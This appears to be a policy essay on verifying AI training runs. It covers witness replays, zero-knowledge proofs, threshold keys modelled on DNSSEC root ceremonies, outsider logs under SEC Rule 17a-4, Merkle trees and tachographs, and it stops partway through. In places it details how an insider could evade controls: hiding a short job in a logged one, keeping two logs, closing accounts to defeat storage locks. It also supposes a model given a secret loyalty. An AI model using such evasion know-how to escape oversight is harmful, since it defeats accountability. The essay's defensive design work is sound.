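*Training Witnesses* offers a way to monitor every update with less computation. The trainer's machine calculates a quick fingerprint of the weights after each update, and a checking program replays about 1% of the updates. Liu and Sharma tested this on language models of up to 2.02 billion parameters. In their main tests, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They caught nearly all data tampering at the levels that earlier research had found harmful, but a single altered update would have only about a 1% chance of being replayed.

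The checking program runs on the trainer's machine for speed and relies on scrambled code. The assumption is that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or modify it unnoticed. This may be reasonable for the intended users, researchers who want to show that they trained a model honestly. It is much less reassuring against a lab whose chief executive can assign a team of engineers to break the program.

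### Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the chip that did the calculation, so the check depends much less on the manufacturer's keys.

Earlier proof systems were far too slow for frontier training. One needed about 250 seconds to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. A previous estimate put the overhead for full training at about 500,000 times the original work. These systems also proved a simplified version of the arithmetic instead of the calculation the GPU had done.

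Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only samples of the training run, using the GPU's own arithmetic. Before training, the lab publishes a hash that covers a private specification of the training procedure, the starting weights and the dataset. The lab then proves that one step, on examples the auditor picks, follows the specification.

During training, the lab publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values for every layer at every step. The auditor installs network taps, devices that hash the data passing between servers. Without the taps, the lab could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened.

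The auditor then picks a step and some of its values. The lab reloads the weights it saved for that step, recomputes the step on its GPUs, and generates a proof that the chosen values follow from the committed weights and data. Any of those values that travelled between servers must also match what the taps recorded. The proof is about 200 kilobytes.

The team estimates that this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because of exact repetition. It expects a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

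These are projections for dense pre-training, meaning the first large run of a model that uses all its weights for every token. The team measured the overhead of exact repetition on a much smaller model and estimated most of the rest. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward calculation in the GPU's own arithmetic. The team plans to start with a model of one million parameters and says a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force a redesign. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, also describes assurance of training as a direction for future research.

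This design also checks only a sample of the training, so it can miss changes. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, proving every step would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The team instead suggests ten complete proofs and 10,600 smaller ones, at a total cost of about $326,000. A single altered step would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected for a complete proof, and most of the smaller proofs cover just one operation.

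Limited storage makes late checks harder. The lab would keep the weights from only the last 100 steps, which already take up 81 terabytes. To prove an older step, it would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint and get exactly the same result.

The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which strongly affects a model's goals. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so the lab would also have to commit to the random numbers used to generate each answer and to the scoring method, including the training history of any reward model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed program can mark the answers. That would leave out training in which a reward model judges tone, helpfulness or deference, and such training could easily give the model a loyalty.

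### Runs outside the record

All of these methods can verify a run the lab declares, but they don't show that no other run took place. The engineer can still fine-tune a copy of the finished weights on another server, and every check of the approved run would pass. The auditor's network taps might reveal extra traffic between the servers they cover, but a job that fits on one server creates no such traffic.

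Shavit's chip snapshots address this problem most directly, because the lab would have to explain weights that it never declared. The snapshots suit long runs better than short ones. If each chip saved one snapshot a day at a random moment, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one of the engineer's sixteen chips saved one during her eleven-minute job. Even if one did, inspectors would have to find that snapshot among the 100,000 that a large cluster produced the same day.

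At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another approach, which tests a machine's memory. A verifier could make the machine fill its spare memory with random data and then query it about that data, which would leave no room for a second model. A complete log of jobs would help in a similar way. But the verifier can test or log only the machines it knows about, and the engineer needs only two machines unknown to the verifier.

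## Splitting control keys among several holders: the internet's root key

Whatever method a verifier uses, a few keys could switch off a training control: those that sign chip firmware, change the list of approved measurements, release the encrypted weights or delete log entries. If one person holds such a key, the chief executive only has to persuade, order or deceive that person.

A threshold scheme makes this harder by requiring several holders to act together. The best-documented example protects the internet's naming system, where outsiders have helped guard the most important key since 2010.

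### Two sites, fourteen officers and a published PIN

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker who forged an answer could send a bank's customers to a fake website, so a security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. Each level certifies the keys of the level below it. The top level, the root zone, is the list of all top-level domains such as .org and .jp. The root key certifies the working keys that an American company, Verisign, uses to sign that list. Software around the world has the public half of the root key built in and uses it to check everything else.

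The non-profit ICANN manages the root key through an affiliate that runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA has two secure facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the key's outside guardians, describes two safes at one of them. One safe contains the hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store the key and sign with it. The other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the modules.

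IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven "crypto officers" to supply their cards before a module will sign anything. None of the officers may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA publishes the cards' PIN, 11223344, in the policy, so security depends on who can physically reach the cards. Another seven people hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and recovering that key takes five of them. No person or organisation may ever hold the whole key, and the holders must prove every year that they still have their shares.

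The officers meet roughly every three months, alternating between the sites. They take their cards from one safe, staff bring the module from the other, and the officers insert three cards one at a time. The participants compare hashes to confirm that the request is really from Verisign, and the module signs it. Each ceremony normally produces three months of signatures. IANA streams the event and then publishes nearly everything. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash.

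### A broken lock and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, technicians came to replace the locks on both safes. One of the old locks failed and its safe wouldn't open. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) raised the possibility of moving the ceremony to Virginia, but that site has its own seven officers, and IANA would presumably have had to gather three of them. Instead, three officers in California agreed to stay on while a locksmith drilled. One of the three, writing for APNIC, recalls that a job of "a few hours" took two days. The ceremony took place that Saturday evening, three days late. The delay did no harm because IANA prepares its signatures well in advance.

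The pandemic forced a bigger compromise two months later. Most officers couldn't travel, so four of them handed their credentials to IANA staff and watched remotely, as Kühne recounts. The staff signed nine months of material instead of three, in case nobody could meet again soon. Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. That worry seems fair, since one organisation now held credentials that had been spread among several independent people. But if the signatures had expired, software that checks them would have started rejecting genuine answers.

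IANA could have managed without the officers' consent. It noted in slides from June 2020 that the facilities were designed to work in a disaster without the minimum number of holders, and that it had already drilled open the boxes of two who had resigned. IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows the same thing if the officers can't attend and time is short. Staff must film the event and attest to what they did.

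The officers can't physically stop IANA from using the root key, though they make it very hard to use the key secretly. This arrangement may be enough for an organisation that has little to gain from misuse and is watched by a technical community, but it would be a poor model for an AI lab. If the cards were in a safe at the lab, the chief executive could have a locksmith open it without persuading three holders. Holders of a training control's keys should keep them on their own premises, and any shared device should be somewhere the lab doesn't control.

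### The key change of October 2026

Drilling open a box would help IANA more than creating a substitute root key, because software elsewhere wouldn't trust the new key until its operators accepted it. The need for acceptance also slows legitimate changes. IANA generated the current key in April 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025, giving software 21 months to adopt it before the switch. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* set the switch for 11 October 2026.

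The change went ahead on that date. Four days later ICANN announced that it had finished as planned, but that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it in March, nearly three years after generating its replacement. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) explains that confusing signals from the root servers led the organization to postpone the only earlier change from October 2017 to October 2018.

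AI chips with a built-in list of firmware signers would have a similar problem. If changing one signer meant changing the public key in every chip, a lab might have to wait years to replace someone who had retired or proved unreliable.

### Secret sharing and threshold signatures

Splitting a key can mean several different things. The standard way to split a secret, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in a curve. Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and forms

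f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

The dealer gives the holders the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 101. The shares are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the secret. The first three would calculate

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Two holders together learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret exactly one curve passes through their two points. Real schemes work the same way with much larger numbers.

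The key is vulnerable when the holders use it, because they have to combine their shares on one machine to sign anything. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the whole key and sign without the holders from then on. For example, if three holders combined their shares to approve a firmware update, whoever copied the key could approve any future update without them.

A threshold signature avoids this because the holders combine their results instead of their shares. The root key is an RSA key, and an RSA signature on a message m is essentially m raised to a secret power d, keeping the remainder after division by a public number N. If three holders have numbers that add up to d, then

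m^d = m^(d₁) × m^(d₂) × m^(d₃) (mod N)

Each holder calculates one factor and sends it in. Multiplying the factors gives an ordinary signature without anyone revealing a share. This version needs all three holders, but more elaborate ones use Shamir's curves so that any three of five can sign. The holders can also create their shares jointly at the start, without a dealer who knows the whole key.

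A key that never exists in one place is safer because nobody can get it by stealing one device or pressuring one administrator, and a single approval never gives anyone permanent control. The holders can also refresh their shares periodically without changing the public key. A retired holder's old share then won't combine with the new ones, but three people who kept their old shares could still use them together.

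IANA instead keeps the complete root key in each working module, and the officers' cards only unlock it for signing. Only the key protecting the backups is split, and recovery would reassemble it.

The simplest alternative is to give each holder their own complete key and have the chip count signatures. The record then shows who signed, which an ordinary threshold signature hides. However, the chip has to support counting, whereas a threshold signature would work on a chip that stores only one public key. NVIDIA could in principle split the key it already uses to sign firmware, but outsiders would have to believe it hadn't kept a copy of the original. A key the holders generated together would therefore be much more convincing.

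### Splitting the keys behind a training control

The table suggests how a lab and five key holders might divide the four powers.

| Power | Possible misuse | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sign firmware | Remove the check for two approvals | The chip maker and four of the five holders |
| Change the approved measurements | Let the engineer's program pass attestation | Four holders to add a program, any two to suspend one |
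| Release the weights | Send the flagship model to an unprotected machine | Automatic release by several holders' servers, each checking attestation |
| Delete log entries | Erase the record of the engineer's job | No such key, or all five holders and a permanent note of the deletion |

Adding a program should require more signatures than suspending one, because a bad addition can give the chief executive a secretly loyal model, while a suspension can delay a launch. Letting two holders suspend a program gives them some power to obstruct the lab, so suspensions should probably lapse after a day or two unless more holders agree.

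Releasing weights is different from signing because a job may need them at night, and no lab will wake five people for every job. The holders could approve a program once and leave the rest to software. Each holder's server would check the machine's attestation report and send its share directly to the approved program. The complete decryption key would exist only in that program's protected memory, but the program needs it there to read the weights, so this key can't be protected quite as well as a signing key.

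These powers also depend on each other. Four honest holders guarding the list of measurements won't help much if one company can sign firmware that reports false measurements. Changing the list of holders or the thresholds needs at least as many signatures as the most dangerous action the change could permit.

### Proposals for joint approval of training runs

Ansari compares three proposals for using shared keys to approve AI training, and likens the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Under Sastry and colleagues' proposal, a training run starts only after all the required parties have signed it. Belfield proposes the same for large runs under an international agreement. The FlexHEG proposal would require all or most of a set of governments to approve the licences that keep chips running.

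No prototype existed in April 2026, and he rated the idea speculative, his lowest grade. The open engineering problems he lists are how to manage the keys and how much delay the approvals would add.

That rating seems right for a treaty between governments but a little harsh for post-training at one lab. The cryptography is decades old, and commercial key services already release keys after checking attestation. A small team could probably build a version that requires three signatures on each approved program. Making a frontier lab's whole training system depend on it would be much harder, and so would finding outsiders whom both the lab and its critics accept.

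The root key procedure is too slow for routine training jobs. IANA scheduled four and a half hours for its November ceremony, and its policy only requires it to be able to arrange one with 30 days' notice. That pace would suit changes to firmware or to the list of holders, but researchers who start hundreds of jobs a day need the automatic route.

### Five keys, two held by the lab

Suppose five keys can authorise a change to the approved programs. The lab holds two and outsiders hold three. The chief executive can order both of the lab's holders to sign, and each outsider has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request.

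If the rule requires three signatures, the lab needs any one outsider, and if it requires five, the lab needs all three. The chances are 27% and 0.1%, as in the earlier example of three cloud providers. If the rule requires four, the lab needs at least two of the three outsiders:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Requiring more signatures also increases delay. The second column of figures in the table shows how often a legitimate change would stall if each outsider were unreachable 5% of the time and the lab's holders were always available. The last row shows what happens if the lab gives its two keys to additional outsiders who are as likely as the others to give way or be unreachable.

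| Rule | Improper request succeeds | Legitimate request stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, lab holds two | 27% | 0.01% |
| 4 of 5, lab holds two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5, lab holds two | 0.1% | 14% |
| 3 of 5, lab holds none | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The last rule beats four of five on both counts. The lab's keys add little protection against its own chief executive, and they reduce the number of independent people who can respond. Among the first three rules, four of five looks like the best compromise, since requiring all five signatures would leave about one urgent safety fix in seven stuck. If the lab fears that three outsiders could act against it, for instance by releasing its weights to a rival, it could have a separate veto over requests it didn't make, without its signatures counting towards the three.

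All these figures assume that the outsiders decide independently. Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, required five of nine keys, but a single company controlled four of them and could still sign with a fifth. In 2022, thieves exploited this to steal more than $600 million. Even a 1% chance of one event capturing all three outsiders, such as a government order or a break-in at a firm that hosts all their keys, would raise the risk under the five-signature rule from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

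### Choosing the holders

IANA picks its own officers, and its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for people with integrity, sound judgement and some understanding of the system, drawn from a wide range of countries. They are volunteers, though IANA offers travel support and a stipend. They go through background checks, and IANA can dismiss an officer who doesn't attend at least one ceremony a year. After five years IANA can require an officer to retire, but it retires at most one for length of service at each regular ceremony, so it can't use this rule to replace a whole group at once.

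A lab shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss its own overseers in this way. A large customer, an audit firm and a regulator could each name a holder, and removing one could require the consent of the others. It would also help to know who hosts each holder's signing software, who could fire the holder, and whether any of them own shares in the lab. The limit on retirements, the yearly proof that holders still have their keys, and the pool of backups are all worth copying. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve people waiting to fill vacancies.

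IANA publishes each key holder's name and country. This lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but it also helps anyone planning a threat or a bribe find a target. For a training control, publication still seems better, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether anonymous holders were friends of the lab's chief executive.

### Coercion and emergencies

The 14 current crypto officers come from 13 countries, which makes it difficult for any one government to pressure enough of them. But both facilities are in the United States, and a government that seized them would have the modules and the cards, so spreading the officers across countries achieves much less than it would if their keys were also spread out. An American lab could place some holders abroad, though the U.S. government might object to foreigners having a say over a model that its military uses.

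A waiting period gives some protection against threats to key holders. If every change that weakened a control were published 48 hours before it took effect, a holder who had signed under duress would have time to warn the others. A secret court order could stop the holder from speaking, so the system should publish each change automatically.

Holders can prepare for some emergencies by signing in advance. The November 2026 logs list separate signings for going ahead with the key change, extending the current phase and backing out. A lab's holders could likewise sign a return to the last approved program in advance, so that the lab could undo a faulty update at once. They shouldn't sign months of future training in advance, because they would be approving programs and data that didn't exist yet. Somebody would still need to be on call to sign a new safety fix.

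### Signing something too complicated to check

IANA's officers have a narrow task because the policy allows the root key to sign only the root zone's set of keys, apart from a signature to prove that IANA possesses the root key. The officers can follow a script and compare hashes without judging whether Verisign's keys are good for the world. They still rely on the signing computer to show them accurately what it is doing, so IANA publishes the software.

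A holder approving a training program would see a hash of perhaps 100,000 lines of code and 10,000 examples. Checking that the hash matches wouldn't reveal a few examples that favour the chief executive. A summary would be easier to read, but the lab would probably write it.

Suppose each of three outside holders reviews the data separately and has a 20% chance of noticing the problem. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all three rely on the same summary, they will probably all notice it or all miss it, and the chance stays near 20%. Each holder therefore needs its own reviewers, with access to the data and to a list of everything that changed since the last approval.

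A single holder who notices a problem can't stop the lab if the others have already signed. Under the four-signature rule, the lab could go ahead with its own two signatures and those of the two outsiders who had noticed nothing. Holders should have to send any objection to all the others, who would then have a day to consider it before the signatures count.

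## Logs kept by an outsider: the US broker-dealer records rule

Key holders can refuse a job submitted for approval. To detect a job that nobody submitted, they need a record of what the lab's machines did, but in the running example the engineer's own team runs the server that keeps that record. American stockbrokers have a similar conflict of interest, because they write and store the records that a regulator would use to prove fraud against them.

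### What Rule 17a-4 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 17a-4 in 1948. The rule requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep many of their business records for three years and some for six. Until recently, they had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

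The rule also required a broker that kept electronic records to engage a third party who could access and download them. The third party promised in writing to give regulators the records if the broker failed to, so a broker's chief executive couldn't block an investigation just by telling staff not to cooperate.

The outsider can hand over whatever is in the archive, but the rule doesn't require it to check that the entries are true or that none are missing.

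Companies that store a broker's records make a separate promise. In the traditional version, they agree to give the SEC "true, correct, complete and current hard copies" on request. Cloud companies objected that they couldn't do this because their customers encrypt the files and hold the keys. The SEC replied that cloud companies still have some control over the files because they can block access to them. The SEC now accepts a weaker promise, in which the company agrees to help "within its ability" and not to obstruct, provided the broker can reach the records without the company's help. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (October 2025), the trade association SIFMA asked the SEC to drop the storage companies' promise altogether.

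The weaker promise would be a bad model for a lab's job log, because if the lab held the only key, the outsider might not be able to read the files it kept.

### An executive instead of an outsider

The weaker promise was one of several changes in the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Another lets brokers use an audit trail instead of WORM. Staff may then change or delete a record, but the system must be able to re-create the original. It must also log the time of each change and, where applicable, who made it. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2022), brokers had long seen little benefit in WORM records.

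Write-once (WORM) storage seems better than an audit trail for a lab's training records. An audit trail suits documents that people need to edit, but a training job's record never needs editing because the lab can correct a mistake by adding a new entry. An administrator at the lab might also be able to tamper with the software that writes the audit trail.

The third change, which matters most here, now lets a broker name one of its own executives, instead of an outsider, to make the promise to regulators. Firms had complained that the old requirement was outdated and that giving a third party access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". The SEC first proposed to abolish the outsider's role.

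Some companies objected, including NCC Group and 17a-4 LLC. NCC Group argued that an independent route to the records gives a broker a clear reason to cooperate from the start. That matters most where a firm is likely to resist a request for its records. 17a-4 LLC had business to lose, since it described regular meetings with clients for whom it acts as the outside party. The SEC kept both options, so either an outside party or an executive can make the promise. An executive who does so can appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists, but stays responsible for what they do.

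An overseer should expect an AI lab to resist. Naming an executive makes sense if the danger is that records get lost or can't be opened, but it would give control of a training log to the people it is meant to restrain. The brokers' worry about leaks still applies, because a lab's weights and data are worth stealing. A job log can avoid most of that risk by storing hashes instead of the files.

### Messages that brokers never recorded

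The largest enforcement campaign under the rule concerned records that never reached an archive. In 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, was investigating some of JPMorgan's trading and had demanded certain messages. It learned from a third party's messages that JPMorgan's traders had been sending personal texts and WhatsApp messages, including some that it had demanded (CFTC, 2021). JPMorgan had kept none of them, and some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing its ban on private apps were using such apps too.

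JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). The next year, sixteen more firms agreed to pay over $1.1 billion. These firms had collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their staff, and the SEC (2022) found that they had not kept most of the business messages on those phones. Senior executives were among the people involved.

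Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, count about 100 SEC actions and more than $2 billion in penalties between December 2021 and January 2025. WORM storage couldn't have helped in any of these cases, because it protects only the records put into it.

The cases also show the value of making a missing record an offence in itself, because the SEC didn't have to prove what the lost messages said. A contract or law could likewise treat any unlogged training job as a violation, whether or not the job harmed the model. But the CFTC discovered JPMorgan's messages because somebody outside the bank had copies. A training job has no outside recipient, so its traces are mostly on the lab's own machines.

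A broad duty to keep records can also lose political support. Two SEC commissioners complained in 2024 that firms had no achievable way to comply, and Choe and Patrone found no similar SEC action after January 2025. The duty still applies. In January 2026 FINRA, the industry's own regulator, fined one firm $750,000, and in February a federal judge let a records charge against another, the broker Arete, proceed. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing the rule's vague test of which messages count as business. A records rule for AI labs should be easier to define, because a program that updates a model's weights is easier to recognise than a message about business.

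### What a job record should contain

A useful record would let an outsider trace a model back to its approvals without seeing the lab's code or data.

| Field | When the system writes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Job number, in an unbroken sequence | Before the job | Whether an entry is missing from the sequence |
| Hashes of the code, settings and any reward model | Before the job | Whether these match the approved versions |
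| Hash of the training data | Before the job | Whether reviewers read the same data |
| Hash of the starting weights | Before the job | Which earlier job produced them |
| Approvers' signatures | Before the job | Who approved which hashes |
| Serial numbers of the chips | Before the job | Whether the machines are on the outsider's list |
| Start and end times | As they happen | How many chip-hours the job used |
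| Hashes of all saved weights | During and after the job | Whether a deployed model came from this job |

Writing the first six fields before the job starts prevents the lab from waiting to see whether it likes the result before recording the job. If a job crashes or someone cancels it, the entry stays open and the lab has to explain it.

The lab must also keep the files behind the hashes, so an investigator can search the training data later. The engineer's 10 million tokens are about 40 megabytes of text, which the lab could easily keep for three years, as brokers keep their messages.

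As with the chain of approved training steps, an outsider's job system or attested hardware should create the log entries, so the engineer can't enter false hashes.

### Hash trees and the problem of two logs

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets an outsider confirm with little computation that nobody has altered a long log.

If the log has eight entries, its keeper hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. Repeating the pairing reduces the eight hashes to four, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

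To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with those three hashes in the right order, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

Proving that an entry is in a log of eight takes three hashes, because 8 = 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so an outsider who saved yesterday's root can tell if somebody has since deleted one of those entries.

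This technology is well tested. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used hash trees since 2013.

However, a dishonest keeper could maintain two logs. It could show a defence ministry one with a proper entry for the altered model, and show the lab's auditor one without that entry, because the auditor would ask to see the approvals. Each log would have its own root, and every proof would be valid against the root of its log. The ministry and the auditor would discover the fraud only by comparing roots.

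Several independent outsiders could make that comparison routine by each saving the latest root and signing a new one only if it extends the last one they signed. A customer would then accept a root only if most of them had signed it. If the keeper signed two roots for contradictory logs, its signatures would be evidence against it.

Copies also protect against ordinary mistakes. JPMorgan lost about 47 million emails because an outside archive company failed to apply a retention setting. The bank noticed in October 2019 that emails from early 2018 were missing, and NBC Chicago reports that investigators in at least twelve cases had requested messages that no longer existed.

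### Storage locks and closed accounts

Cloud companies sell storage that even a customer's administrators can't erase. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock, so a chief executive could have an administrator do it. In compliance mode, nobody, including the root user, can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period.

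The lock applies to one version of a file. Users can still add a newer version under the same name, or a marker that makes the file appear deleted. The locked version remains, but an inspector has to know to ask for older versions.

A customer can get around the lock by closing the account. The root user can close a stand-alone account, and a company that groups its accounts can close one from its central console. AWS keeps the contents for 90 days, during which the customer can reopen the account, and then deletes them. AWS makes an exception for trails in CloudTrail, its service for recording account activity, but the exception wouldn't cover a job log stored as ordinary files.

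Google Cloud similarly doesn't allow a customer to delete a locked storage bucket until every file in it has reached the end of its retention period. But according to a reply on the Google Cloud Community forum, a customer can delete the whole project containing the bucket after removing a safeguard against accidental deletion.

The 90 days would give an outsider time to seek a court order, if the outsider noticed the closure. A simpler arrangement would be for the outsider to own the account and let the lab only add entries. The lab's chief executive then couldn't close the account, but could still tell staff to stop sending entries.

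### Reconciling the log with chip-hours

Omission is the main weakness of any job log. Hash trees and storage locks protect the entries that exist, and the engineer can avoid both by starting her job without creating one. An outsider can look for missing jobs by comparing the log with the total time available on the lab's chips:

unexplained time = total chip-hours − logged jobs − idle time − repairs

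For one day on a cluster of 100,000 chips, the figures might be

2,400,000 − 2,190,000 − 130,000 − 70,000 = 10,000 chip-hours

The engineer's job used about three chip-hours, so more than 3,000 jobs of that size could fit in the unexplained time. The table shows how much work could go undetected at different levels of error in the daily total.

| Error in the total | Chip-hours that could disappear | Number of jobs like the engineer's |
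|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 800 |
| 0.01% | 240 | 80 |
| 0.000125% | 3 | 1 |

Rounding alone can cause an error big enough to hide her job. Suppose the cluster runs 5,000 jobs a day on 64 chips each, and the log rounds each job's length to the nearest minute. The typical error in the total, measured as a standard deviation, is

64 × (1/√12) ÷ 60 × √5,000 ≈ 22 chip-hours

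Recording times to the second would cut this to about 0.4 chip-hours. Idle time and repairs are harder to measure that precisely, because someone has to decide what counts as idle, and the lab's technicians report the repairs.

Checking each chip separately works much better. The engineer's eleven-minute job takes up about 0.8% of the day on each chip it uses, compared with one part in 800,000 of the cluster's total chip time. The average chip here is idle for 78 minutes a day, so the job could still pass as idle time. But if the compute provider's measurements show sixteen chips under heavy load while the log lists them as idle, the outsider knows which machines to ask about and when.

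The engineer could also hide her job inside a logged one. If an approved job on the same sixteen chips took seven and a half hours, she could run hers right after it and record the approved job as 11 minutes longer. The chip-hours would balance exactly, and a 2.4% difference in length would look normal. An outsider's job system would have to record the end time itself to prevent this. Reconciliation also can't cover machines the outsider doesn't know about.

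Website certificates suggest another way to discourage omissions from a log. Browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from public log operators to include it, so a website's owner has a strong reason to get it logged. A defence ministry could give a lab a similar reason to log its jobs by refusing any model without a complete training record.

### The order to preserve OpenAI's logs

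A court can also make a lab keep records. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, feared that it was deleting ChatGPT conversations that could help their case. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. It objected that the order harmed its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September.

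The order overrode OpenAI's normal deletion rules for more than four months, and its chief executive couldn't have prevented that by instructing an engineer. But OpenAI kept the logs on its own systems, where its own staff controlled them. If some had gone missing, the publishers would have had no independent copy to prove it. The main safeguard was the threat of punishment by the court, which may be enough for a company with a great deal to lose.

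The order also covered the model's output to users, not how OpenAI trained it, and it came only after the publishers had sued. A judge can order a lab to keep its training log, but that won't produce a record of a job that nobody logged. A training control therefore has to require log entries from the outset, with a copy going to an outsider as each job starts. Such a log should raise fewer privacy objections than OpenAI's did, because it would contain hashes and times instead of private conversations.

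## Tachographs in lorries and coaches

European law requires haulage and coach companies to install a recorder, called a tachograph, in their own vehicles, and combines this with roadside checks. The police can stop a lorry on a public road even if its journey is not being recorded, whereas a training job that nobody logs may leave no trace outside the lab.

The tachograph records when a driver drives, does other work and rests. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) sets out the limits these records help enforce. A driver may normally drive for up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Driving time is limited to 56 hours a week and 90 hours in any two weeks. The rules have long covered goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and passenger vehicles that carry more than nine people.

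### Who gains from a false record

The employer usually has the most to gain. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) put staff costs at 30 to 40% of a haulier's operating costs, so a company whose drivers work illegal hours can undercut its rivals. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, from ROADPOL, the European network of traffic police, also suggests competitive pressure as a motive. A driver may gain too, perhaps by earning a bonus or getting home sooner, but bears the fatigue and the risk of a crash.

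The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) bans companies from giving drivers incentives that could encourage tachograph misuse. It also makes companies liable for their drivers' tachograph offences, though a country may limit this to companies that neglected their own duties. Before the regulation, the European Commission had found that some countries could prosecute a driver who followed the company's orders but could not prosecute the company. A rule for AI labs that punished only the person who started an unapproved job would likewise punish an engineer who followed the lab's orders and leave the lab unpunished.

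### Who holds the cards and keys

In a digital tachograph, a sensor on the gearbox detects the vehicle's movement and sends an encrypted signal to the recorder in the cab. An approved workshop pairs the two devices and seals the connection. The recorder stores the vehicle's speed and distance, the driver's identity, any faults, and the name of the workshop that calibrated or repaired it. Downloaded data carry a digital signature, so a company can't alter its copy unnoticed.

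Access to the recorder depends on a smart card. National authorities issue four types:

| Card | Holder | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | One named driver, for up to five years | Identifies the driver and stores his or her activities |
| Company | The haulier or coach operator | Reading and downloading the company's own data |
| Workshop | Named staff at an approved workshop, for up to one year | Activating, testing and calibrating the recorder |
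| Control | Inspectors and police | Reading the data in recorders and on driver cards |

Recorders and cards also contain cryptographic keys, which *Appendix 11* of the tachograph specifications arranges in three levels. A European authority, under the Commission's responsibility, holds the top private key and uses it to certify each country's key. Each country uses its own private key to certify the keys in recorders and cards. In the first digital system, the recorder and the workshop card each held part of the key for pairing a sensor, so a haulier couldn't pair a new sensor without a workshop card.

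The haulier therefore owns the recorder but can't issue itself a workshop card or certify a new device. The manufacturer can't change any hardware or software without first notifying the authority that approved the model. AI chip makers usually face no such check on their firmware.

The regulation also makes exceptions for repairs and lost cards. A mechanic who has to break a seal to repair the vehicle must leave a written statement on board giving the time and the reason, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days. A driver who loses a card can normally keep driving for up to 15 days. A lab's technicians would need similar exceptions when they open sealed servers, but the engineer's eleven-minute job could run more than 900 times in seven days.

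### From paper discs to satellite positions

Older tachographs drew the driver's activities on a waxed paper disc. The table shows how the rules have changed since then. The last three dates come from Ireland's Road Safety Authority (RSA).

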